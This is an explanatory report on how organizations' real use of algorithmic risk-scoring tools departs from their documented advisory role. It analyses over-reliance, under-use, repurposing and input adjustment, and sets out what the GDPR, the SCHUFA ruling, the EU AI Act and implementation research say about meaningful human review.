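# How the actual use of AI systems in organizations departs from their documented role

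## What a documented role is, and four ways that use departs from it

Public agencies, courts, police forces and companies use software to help make decisions about people, such as whether to pay a benefit claim, investigate a family, release a defendant or interview an applicant. Some of this software learns patterns from past cases, and some applies a short, fixed formula. Either way, the organization usually describes it as a *decision support tool*, meaning that its output informs a person, who makes the decision.

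That description is part of the system's *documented role*, which is the purpose that a law, policy, manual or public register gives the system and the duties of the person using it. *Actual use* is what staff do with the system in daily work, including not using it. When the two differ, outsiders have difficulty noticing because they can often read the documents but can rarely watch the work.

### Where organizations write the role down

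The role is usually spread over several documents. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 documents from around the world that give official rules or guidance on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are policy guidance, and ten concern contested American risk assessments, in the criminal courts and in child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

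Documented roles often use similar wording to leave decisions to people. Under a Canadian government directive on high-impact federal decisions, "the final decision must be made by a human". Allegheny County's human services department stresses that "supervisors have full discretion over call screening decisions". Northpointe, the company behind a risk score called COMPAS, wants staff to "use their professional judgment and override the computed risk as appropriate".

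A vendor's statement like Northpointe's can carry legal weight. The European Union's AI Act relies on a system's "intended purpose". According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, the page with the Act's definitions, this is the purpose the provider specifies in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and even the sales materials. The buyer's procurement file holds the tender and the contract, which record what the organization wanted at the time of purchase, possibly years before anyone wrote the current staff manual.

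Public registers are newer. The UK's, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. It held over 50 records when the UK government published *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The guidance for officials, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), includes a fictional record for a council that allocates secondary school places by algorithm. The record has fields for the supplier, staff training, the information the tool gives staff, and how they review it. Officers can override the tool, and a director approves the result. Yet in one field the tool "makes a recommendation for the allocation of places", and in another the automated process "makes approx. 3000 decisions" a year. That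 may just be loose drafting, but the record is meant as a model, and it leaves unclear whether the tool advises or decides even before any staff have used it.

The same guidance estimates that a record takes three to five hours to write, and advises officials to have senior leaders and the communications team approve it. A register entry is therefore good evidence of the documented role but weak evidence of actual use. The documents can also contradict one another. For instance, a vendor may sell a tool for sorting paperwork while the buyer's manual tells staff to rank people with it. Anyone who claims that staff are departing from the documented role therefore has to name the document they mean.

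### From data entry to sign-off

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 housing claims a month. A caseworker types the answers from each application into software, which turns them into a *risk score*, a number or category that estimates how likely an outcome is. Here the score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how likely the claim is to contain an error that would lead to an overpayment. The recommended action changes at a score called the *cutoff*, which the office has set at 70. Below 70, staff run the ordinary checks and pay. At 70 or above, the software recommends holding the payment and opening an investigation.

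The next step is review, in which the manual requires the caseworker to read the whole file, weigh the score alongside the documents, and release the payment if the file shows that the claim is sound. The caseworker then signs off on the decision by name. A decision that differs from the recommendation is an *override*, and the *override rate* is the share of recommendations that staff override.

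The office itself chooses the cutoff. If managers lower it to 60, more families wait for their money, although no family's score has changed.

Each month 100 claims reach the cutoff. Because the office is invented, we know the truth about every claim, which a real office would not. Sixty of the claims contain an error and 40 are sound. For 30 of the sound claims, a document on file, such as a payslip, proves it. For the other ten, even a careful reader could not tell from the file that the software was wrong. A caseworker who follows the manual exactly will therefore override 30 recommendations and hold 70 claims. Ten of those holds will be wrong, but through no fault of the caseworker.

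### One manual, four practices

Suppose now that the caseworkers glance at the score and sign. They override two recommendations and hold 98 claims. This is *over-reliance*, which means following the system when the evidence in the case should have led to an override. It happens 28 times a month. The ten claims that nobody could have cleared from the file don't count as over-reliance.

Researchers often define over-reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines it as accepting incorrect advice, which would make the figure 38. That definition works when an experimenter knows every right answer, but it seems fairer to judge staff by the information they had at the time.

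One source of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. Green distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A caseworker commits an error of commission by holding a claim despite the payslip, and an error of omission by paying an obviously faulty claim because it scored only 40 and so raised no alert. Over-reliance can also occur without the bias, as when a caseworker distrusts the score but follows it for fear of blame. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, and the behavior is what appears in an office's records.

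In the same office, under the same manual, the caseworkers might instead ignore the scores and pick out suspicious claims using their own judgment. Of the 100 flagged claims, they happen to hold 20 and pay 80, including 45 with real errors. This is *under-use*, ignoring a system that policy requires staff to use or consider. All 80 payments count as overrides because they differ from the recommendation, even though nobody considered the recommendations. Under-use also differs from what Raees and Papangelis call under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. A caseworker who studies the score carefully and wrongly rejects it makes an error of judgment but stays within the documented role.

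Suppose instead that the caseworkers handle the 100 flagged claims as documented, but a manager also uses the score to allocate the office's small hardship fund. Forty households apply each month, there is money for 30, and the manager turns down the ten with the highest scores. The score estimates errors in housing paperwork and has no established connection with need. This is *repurposing*, which means using a system for a decision, a stage or a group of people it was not documented for. The ten refusals do not appear in the record of overrides, because the software never made a recommendation about the fund.

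The last practice is *input adjustment*, changing the answers entered into a system to obtain the output one wants. One question on the entry form is whether the income documents are complete, and a "no" adds 15 points. A caseworker who has seen the payslip and is sure that a family's claim is sound finds that it scores 78 because another document is missing. The caseworker changes the answer to "yes", the score falls to 63, and the recommendation disappears. Staff can also push a score up to get a case looked at. If staff lower the scores this way for 25 of the 30 provably sound claims and openly override the other five, they hold 70 claims and pay 30, exactly as the manual was meant to ensure. But the software now has 75 recommendations on record with five overrides, a rate of about 7%, and an analyst checking its accuracy will find 25 fewer mistakes than it made.

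| Practice in the invented office | Recommendations on record | Overrides on record | Originally flagged claims held |
|---|---|---|---|
| As documented | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Over-reliance | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Under-use | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Repurposing | 100 | 30 | 70, plus ten hardship refusals |
| Input adjustment | 75 | 5 | 70 |

Real offices can mix these patterns. If one team over-relies on the score and another team of equal size ignores it, their pooled override rate is 41%, which looks like healthy skepticism.

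Older research on automation uses different terms for some of these departures. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on a system "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". "Misuse" is now ambiguous because the AI Act also refers to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the European Commission describes as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior. That is closer to repurposing. A caseworker who decides housing claims by accepting the score without review commits misuse in the 1997 sense, even though the vendor intended the score for that decision.

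### Agreement, and the test for nominal oversight

A reviewer should agree with the software when it is right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that nobody is reviewing. In a month when all 100 flagged claims contained errors, a careful caseworker and one who never opened a file would both hold all 100.

A little algebra shows how far the override rate can mislead. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that the file shows to be wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of all other recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The override rate *r* is then

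*r* = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

The over-reliant caseworkers have *w* = 0.30, *c* = 2/30 and *f* = 0, so *r* is 2%. Conscientious caseworkers with much better software (*w* = 0.02) would have the same *r* if they caught every provable mistake (*c* = 1) and made no needless overrides (*f* = 0). The same low rate can therefore result from over-reliance or careful review, and a high rate doesn't prove careful review either. Caseworkers who override 30% of recommendations at random match the documented figure of 30 overrides, yet they catch only nine of the 30 provable mistakes and release 21 claims they had no grounds to release. Bad overrides are also a practical concern, since about two-thirds of overrides in the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) rejected correct advice.

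Since *c* is what matters, *nominal oversight* can be defined as review that exists on paper but would not change the outcome when the system is wrong. The test is whether a person's review would have changed the outcome of a case if the system had been wrong about it. The careful caseworker's review would have done so whenever the file contains the evidence, but the review of the caseworker who never opens a file would not, even in a month when every recommendation is right.

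*Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition of the popular phrase "human in the loop", in which human input stays in the process "at some level", and finds it so vague as to be practically meaningless. Every row of the table above would satisfy this definition, so the phrase can't distinguish between them.

A second counterfactual question, about influence, is whether the person would have decided differently without the system's advice. Researchers can measure this by recording people's first answers, showing them the advice, and counting how often they change their answers to match it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this measure the "switch fraction". Being influenced by the advice does not make a person's oversight nominal. A caseworker who changes a first answer because the software was right may still be a good check on it.

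Oversight can also be nominal through no fault of the reviewer. If the office gives caseworkers the score without the file, or requires a manager's approval for every override and the manager never approves one, even a diligent caseworker will change nothing. Nominal oversight is a property of the whole arrangement, unlike over-reliance, which is a fault in how someone handles a case. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, adopts four conditions for effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): a means of intervening, the information needed to judge the output, the authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The caseworkers in both examples have suitable intentions, but they lack information in the first and authority in the second.

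Oversight can also be real for some people and nominal for others within a single procedure. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example from recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. Software marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The manager might well catch an applicant wrongly marked green but would not catch one wrongly marked red, and an average over all the applicants would hide this difference.

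The counterfactual is hard to observe because an office rarely knows which of its recommendations were wrong. An office can test for it by placing a *seeded case*, a test case with a known right answer, among real ones to see whether a reviewer catches an error. The benefits office would learn more about *c* from ten flagged claims, each with a conclusive payslip in its file, than from a year of override rates.

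### Gaps at the start and gaps that grow

People use "drift" both for practice that has moved away from the manual and for practice that never followed it, but these two gaps need separate names. (Machine learning engineers also use the word for changes in incoming data that make a model less accurate.)

An *initial gap* exists from the first day of use, so "drift" is the wrong word for it, since nobody's conduct has changed. Suppose that reading a file properly takes 20 minutes and the system flags a hundred claims a month. Reviewing them all would take about 33 hours. If the office has budgeted ten hours, each claim gets six minutes, and the review described in the manual has never taken place.

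A *growing gap* opens later. The caseworkers might override 30 recommendations a month at first, 20 by the summer and two by the following January, though the software and the type of claims stay the same. The hardship fund would be another example if the manager began using the score for it a year after launch.

An inspector who visits once, in January, can't tell these histories apart, because either office would show two overrides. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, since better software would produce the same fall with no gap. To show that a gap has grown, one needs evidence of practice from at least two dates, some idea of how often the system was wrong at each, and the old manuals. The old manuals matter because a manager who notices that staff no longer read the files can rewrite the manual to require only a brief check of the score, which closes the gap without changing what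 staff do.

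## What laws and policies say the human must do

Official documents are good evidence of what a legislature, agency or vendor has promised that a person will do, but some of these promises are much weaker than others. Of the 41 documents Green collected, 20 restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means. Another 14 emphasize that people keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

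The "solely" documents are all laws or bills. They ban or limit decisions made with no human involvement, or give the people affected extra rights, often including the right to have a person review the decision afterwards. Ten of the 14 discretion documents concern the contested American risk assessments. New Jersey's courts, for example, write that their pretrial risk score does not "replace judicial discretion". Under that wording, a judge may disagree with the score but isn't obliged to check anything. None of the seven "meaningful" documents gives a precise definition, though Green finds three common elements. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the software, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output.

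Another collection might have different proportions, since Green deliberately included documents about two controversial kinds of tool. The proportions matter less than how little most of the documents require. A caseworker who signs every recommendation without opening a file arguably satisfies a "solely" rule, because a person was involved. The same caseworker satisfies a discretion rule, because they were free to override any recommendation. Only a requirement of meaningful input clearly excludes nominal oversight.

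### Green's objections and his alternative

Green first objects that people can't do what these policies require. In most of the experiments he reviews, people were bad at telling when an algorithm was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. He adds that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes, which can be harder than making the original prediction.

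This argument seems strongest when the reviewer and the software have the same information. A caseworker with a payslip that the software never processed can see that a claim is sound without being a better forecaster than the software. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County that found child welfare staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. So the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is probably too strong, although it may be true of many offices.

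Green's second objection is that oversight policies legitimize faulty tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change one. Arguably, the court only had to decide whether the score had harmed Loomis, but its ruling gives later judges little guidance on how much weight to give a score.

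Policies that name a person as the safeguard also provide someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the technology vendors and the police chief blamed the people who had used the system. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", despite having acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bear more of the responsibility because they chose to put such a tool into use.

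Green would put the burden of proof on agencies rather than drop human review and let the software decide. An agency would have to write a report justifying why it should use an algorithm for the decision at all. Some uses would be banned outright, and the more a decision depends on individual discretion, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. If people are to oversee the tool, the report must include evidence that they can. Green suggests testing the arrangement on laypeople, then on practitioners in a laboratory, and monitoring it after launch.

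In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the city council approves it. As of 2022, none of the policies Green examined required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment.

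A weakness of the laboratory stage is that practitioners in a study know they are being watched and usually have time to read the case. Staff whose office gives them too little time for each file could pass the test and still miss errors at work. Green's scheme would therefore depend heavily on the later monitoring, which he describes in less detail than the steps before launch.

### "Solely", and what SCHUFA changed

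The best-known "solely" rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards.

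Human oversight takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", according to joint guidelines that Europe's privacy regulators issued in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The regulators thereby rejected a literal reading, under which Article 22 stops applying as soon as a person signs off. The UK's data protection regulator advised in 2020 that Article 22 still applies when a human has merely "rubber-stamped" a decision.

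The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since put the idea into statute. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). The Act does not specify how much involvement is enough.

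The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender relies on it heavily. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. Without the ruling, SCHUFA could say that it decided nothing, because the bank made the lending decision. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) explains the ruling in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), a legal opinion on tools that select tax returns and benefit applications for checks. It interprets the ruling to mean that a score has a significant effect when the bank almost always follows it, so that the score in effect determines who gets credit.

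Under the SCHUFA ruling, a vendor that describes its score as advice in every contract can still be making automated decisions, depending on how its customers' staff use the score. How often a lender follows the score isn't enough to settle this, because careful staff would also almost always follow an excellent score. A regulator would need evidence of what staff do when the score is wrong.

Under the Dutch opinion, any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual can count as a "decision", so a person must review the choice before those consequences follow. A tax office may therefore let software flag returns as risky without a specific law permitting it, provided that any significant consequences follow only after meaningful review. An ordinary extra check usually isn't a significant consequence. The reviewing official has to know how the selection works and understand how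 it shapes the final decision.

Automatically storing or sharing the risk label for other purposes will often require specific legislation unless a person meaningfully reviews it. A benefits office that automatically passed its error scores to the manager of a hardship fund could break this rule even if its caseworkers followed the manual on every housing claim.

### What would make a review meaningful

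The most detailed criteria are in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the same authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The draft is a set of questions for organizations to ask themselves about the reviewers, the technology, the process and the governance around them.

Many of the questions concern obstacles that can exist even when reviewers have a written right to override the system. In one of the draft's examples, a monitoring system emails a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert is linked to the wrong person, but was never told how to correct the system. In another, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer who can look beyond the data notices a dentist appointment. The draft asks whether reviewers can add such information, how long they have for each case, and whether they face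 trouble for disagreeing. It also warns that a red risk score can suggest fraud before the reviewer has read anything.

The authority suggests counting overrides, but only as a starting point for further investigation. It also recommends planting misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice, the seeded-case method, which it calls "mystery shopping". It suggests mixing randomly chosen people into the flagged cases so that reviewers can't assume there is a good reason to suspect everyone. The authority acknowledges in the draft that watching reviewers can make them less willing to challenge the software.

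The draft sets no minimum time per case, saying that this depends on the context, and no share of planted errors that a reviewer should catch. Some flexibility is sensible, since a fraud investigation needs more care than a parking permit. But an organization could answer every question and still not know whether its review is good enough for Article 22. Respondents to the consultation asked for clearer definitions and wanted to know the document's legal status, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025).

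The authority published the final guidance in July 2025. Its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents it as practical help. The guidance leaves open when an outcome counts as a "decision" and when a decision affects someone significantly, and the authority planned further work on the second question. The final version kept override rates as something to monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

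### The AI Act's duties, which do not apply yet

The EU's AI Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, the organization that uses it. Both have duties when a system is "high-risk", a category that includes many uses in employment, education and law enforcement.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the AI Act mentions by name.

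Nearly all of these requirements concern what the system lets people do. A provider can supply a clear interface, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, but the customer's staff may never press the button. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. An inspector would probably struggle to establish that a caseworker had remained aware of automation bias.

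Article 14 has a more concrete rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can be especially serious.

Article 26, as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires deployers to use a system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. Deployers remain free to organize their own resources. A regulator might well argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file, but Article 26 does not limit caseloads.

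Deployers must also monitor the system's operation, report risks and incidents, and keep logs for at least six months, according to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months of logs may be too little to reveal a growing gap between the system's actual use and its documented role. If caseworkers become less careful over a year, an office that kept logs only for the minimum period will have deleted the early ones before anyone can compare them with the later ones.

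As of December 2026, neither article binds anyone. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a few days beforehand the EU postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the main reason was that the technical standards companies need to demonstrate compliance weren't ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

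Public bodies may have more time to comply for systems they already use. Under the transitional rule in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, providers and deployers of these systems have until August 2, 2030, unless a significant change in design makes the duties apply sooner. A welfare agency could therefore use an existing risk score for almost four more years before it has to comply with Articles 14 and 26. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

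The Omnibus changed the dates for the two articles but not their wording. No organization has yet had to comply with the AI Act's oversight duties, so the evidence so far on how people use these systems is of little use for judging whether those duties work. The Omnibus also softened the AI literacy duty, which was already in force. Under the new text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, organizations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

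### Why it pays to call a system advisory

Human oversight is one of the duties the AI Act attaches to high-risk systems. Under the GDPR, however, a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions. An organization may therefore avoid a set of legal duties with little effort by documenting its system as advice to a person who decides.

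The AI Act creates a related incentive earlier, when providers assess for themselves whether a system is high-risk. They can conclude that it is not, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission proposed dropping the requirement to register such systems in the EU database. Cooley reports that legislators refused, so outsiders will at least be able to see who has claimed the exemption.

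Agencies can also use advisory wording to respond to public concerns. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for job seekers. Green notes that when people raised concerns, the agency called it a mere "second opinion" that required human review.

In the United States, Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires extra safeguards when a federal AI system's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. For these "high-impact" uses, agencies must assess the system's impact, train staff adequately and give people a way to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

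The Department of Homeland Security's public inventory includes several tools that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact. The department classified them as not high-impact because, it said, it did not fully rely on their outputs when making decisions or taking action. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) disputes that reasoning. Froude works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward and is a firm critic of the department's immigration enforcement, but quotes some of the department's explanations.

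One of the tools is a surveillance tower at the border. It detects movement, estimates whether the moving object is a person, and alerts border agents. The department says the system "merely alerts" agents when something it has learned to recognize comes into view. This is partly right, because the alert contains no judgment about who the person is or whether they have broken a law, and an agent still has to decide what to do.

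Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where the department sends them, and that even an encounter with armed agents can seriously affect a migrant. The memorandum's wording helps this argument because it refers to "a" principal basis, so an agent's judgment and the tower's alert could both qualify. A department that doesn't "fully" rely on an output may still be using it as a principal basis.

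Froude's broader claim, that people can't independently review an output because they can't unsee it, is less persuasive as a legal test. Almost any information influences the person who reads it, so nearly every tool would be high-impact by that standard. The point about selection is more persuasive, because an agent can dismiss a false alert by looking at the camera image but can't find a person the tower missed by reviewing alerts.

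The department may be describing its practice accurately. But agencies have reason to write that a human reviews the output whether their oversight is careful or nominal, so the statement does little to show an outsider which kind of agency wrote it. A document is more informative about practice when it contains an admission its author had reason to avoid.

In 2025 the Dutch tax administration admitted that in some cases no human intervened after its tools made a selection, or that it did not know whether anyone did. The Dutch data protection authority's legal opinion of the previous October had treated a tax assessment made after a manual check as generally outside Article 22 of the GDPR, on the assumption that the check involved meaningful human intervention. The authority said it had not investigated what happened in practice. It then sent the tax administration a list of questions, and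 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) describes the answers. The administration was using more than 100 selection tools, and for over half of them the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no documented justification.

Some of those cases may have been lawful, since a selection with no significant consequences doesn't require human review. But the authority could not tell from the available information whether the tax administration complied with Article 22, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's internal briefing *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). The administration promised a plan for checking its tools by December 1, 2025.

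## What implementation research says about why practice departs from plan

The Dutch tax administration did not know whether a person had reviewed some of its selections. Implementation research, the study of how organizations put policies and tools into daily use, offers several explanations for how this can happen. The best-known ones predate today's predictive software, and they differ on whether practice departs from the manual from the start or drifts away from it over time.

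### Scarce time, legitimacy and users' own purposes

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public and have a good deal of discretion. They have more cases than they can handle properly, and Lipsky argued that extra resources bring little relief because better services attract more demand. The workers therefore ration their effort by developing routines, sorting people into rough types and giving full attention to only a few. In his view, these routines become the policy that the public experiences.

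If scarce time is the main cause of shortcuts, they should increase with workload. Caseworkers with 100 files, for example, should skip more checks than caseworkers with 20.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, look instead at what an organization needs from outsiders. The results of schools, hospitals and government agencies are hard to measure, so funders and the public judge them partly by whether they have the accepted departments, professions and procedures. An organization may adopt these to appear legitimate even if they don't suit its work. Enforcing them strictly would then disrupt the work, and inspecting them would create a public record of the mismatch. Organizations usually respond by *decoupling* procedure from practice. Managers keep the formal procedure, staff work in their own way, and neither group checks closely whether the two match. Meyer and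 Rowan don't consider this fraudulent, since committed staff often work hard informally to make up for rules that don't fit.

The theory predicts that similar organizations will have similar procedures but varied practices, and that those that depend most on appearances will avoid inspection. An agency that adopted a tool to satisfy a funder and then spent years checking that staff used it would be evidence against the theory.

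Risk scores can help an organization's reputation. Viljoen and Vincent (2020), in *Risk Assessments for Violence and Reoffending*, cite scholars who think agencies adopt these tools largely to create a paper trail. One assessor said the tools "back you up if something goes wrong". A completed form provides that benefit even if the decision doesn't depend on it.

Wanda Orlikowski's *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* (2000) compares how several groups used Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and messages. At a large consulting firm, many consultants barely used it because the firm rewarded individual billable work much more than sharing knowledge. Technical staff at the same firm used it to solve problems together. Orlikowski concluded that a technology's role comes from what people repeatedly do with it, and she called the resulting pattern a "technology-in-practice".

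This predicts that groups with different incentives will use the same software differently, regardless of the manual's instructions. Almost any theory is consistent with some variation, so a fair test would have to specify in advance which group will ignore the software and which will rely on it.

### Shortcuts that accumulate

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes *practical drift*, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. The book examines a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Planners had written detailed rules to coordinate the aircraft, but over three years of mostly quiet patrols the units had adapted them to their own work. Helicopter crews, for example, routinely stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. Such habits made sense within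 each unit and had caused no visible harm before the shootdown. Drift becomes dangerous when units suddenly depend on one another, because each still assumes that the others are following the written rules.

A benefits office could drift in the same way. Caseworkers might stop opening files because the score is usually right, while the software team might tolerate more false alarms because it assumes caseworkers read the files. Snook's explanation predicts that practice starts close to the manual and moves away from it during uneventful periods. It would not fit an office where staff skipped as many checks in the first month as in the third year.

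Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a more open process, in which the people involved mostly followed NASA's review procedures and recorded their reasoning. Engineers had expected the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets to stay undamaged. After a 1981 flight they found damage, analyzed it and judged the risk acceptable. That judgment became the baseline for later decisions about further damage, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. Vaughan calls this pattern the *normalization of deviance*.

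The two accounts therefore predict different paperwork. An auditor should find an old manual that nobody follows after practical drift, and a series of memos in which people accepted slightly larger exceptions each time after normalization of deviance. Vaughan's explanation would not fit if the exceptions grew without anyone discussing them.

Snook and Vaughan each worked backwards from a disaster. That method can show how one gap grew, but not how often organizations take similar shortcuts without harm, or notice them and return to the rules.

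### Measuring fidelity, and the dispute over adaptation

Testing these explanations requires measuring the gap between plan and practice. *Implementation fidelity* is the degree to which staff deliver a program or use a tool as its developers intended. Viljoen and Vincent explain that measuring it in risk assessment means checking whether assessors rated every item, followed the scoring instructions, and assessed the right people at the required intervals. Fidelity also depends on the quality of the interviews. A separate measure, the completion rate, is the number of people assessed divided by the number who should have been.

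The results vary widely. In one analysis of 97,000 completed forms for a common reoffending tool, cited by Viljoen and Vincent, 14% of the forms should have been invalidated because items were missing, and arithmetic errors put 9% of offenders in too high a risk category. In a study of several probation offices, most offices completed 80% to 100% of the required assessments, but one completed only 42% because local judges did not support the tool. In another study, staff carried out only half of the required reassessments, and 31% of the ones they did were copies of the previous assessment.

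An office can do well on all these measures even if the tool doesn't affect any decisions. Viljoen and Vincent imagine a women's prison where case managers complete the assessments correctly, then write treatment plans that don't address the problems they recorded. Researchers who checked only the assessments would conclude that the prison had implemented the tool successfully.

Some departures may also be improvements. Supporters of strict fidelity argue that the evidence for a program may not apply once local staff have altered it. Those who favor adaptation point out that the original trial took place elsewhere, with different clients and perhaps more money. In *The Fidelity-Adaptation Debate* (1987), Blakely and colleagues found that organizations that stayed close to the original program tended to get better results. Local additions also helped, but changes to the program's existing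 parts made no clear difference. Chambers, Glasgow and Stange went further in *The Dynamic Sustainability Framework* (2013), arguing that programs should keep changing as organizations learn from using them.

A common compromise is to protect a program's core and let staff adapt the rest. For a risk score, the core is fairly easy to identify. An officer can probably reword an interview question without much harm, but if the officer enters a false answer, the developers' data no longer show what the resulting score means.

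Overrides are harder to classify, because many tools allow them. The main model of rehabilitation behind probation tools permits occasional exceptions for clearly specified reasons, as Miller and Palmer (2020) explain in *Juvenile Probation Officer Decision-Making in a Reforming State*. Some clinical tools let the assessor add risk factors and reach an overall judgment without a formula. An override can therefore be fully consistent with the tool's intended use, and counting every disagreement with the score as noncompliance will exaggerate the gap between plan and practice.

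Outcomes could show whether an adaptation is an improvement, but the evidence on them is weak even for the documented use. According to Viljoen and Vincent, four of 12 studies found that violence fell after a risk tool was adopted, and the other eight found no significant change or mixed results. They still consider the tools better than unstructured judgment at predicting reoffending. But it would be premature to assume that an officer who sets the tool aside is making worse decisions about supervision.

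### Officers who complete the form and set it aside

Some of the most direct evidence on compliance comes from probation, where officers often have to complete a *risk and needs tool*, a structured questionnaire about a person's criminal history and circumstances. The tool produces a risk score and a list of problems, such as drug use, that may contribute to offending and that services might change. Policy typically requires officers to supervise higher-risk people more closely and to address the listed problems.

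Miller and Maloney (2013), in *Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools*, analyzed a national survey of American community corrections staff, focusing on 1,087 people whose agencies required them to complete a tool and base decisions on it. About 48% completed the tool and generally applied it, 12% did neither consistently, and 40% were what Miller and Maloney call "formal" compliers, who completed the tool without fully applying it. These formal compliers often made decisions that did not match the result, and some manipulated the information they entered.

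The 40% figure is a share of staff, not of decisions. Miller and Maloney used latent class analysis, which groups respondents with similar patterns of answers, so a formal complier may still follow the tool in many cases. The answers were self-reported, and people may be reluctant to admit that they ignore a required tool or falsify its inputs.

Observation produced a much lower estimate of use. Viglione, Rudes and Taxman, in *Misalignment in Supervision* (2015), studied officers in two adult probation settings. According to *Danielle Rudes*, a summary of the research by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, all of the officers used the tool routinely, but they administered it in different ways and did not link the scores to their decisions. Officers referred to the tool in about 3% of 69 observed meetings with probationers and used it to plan the case in only one.

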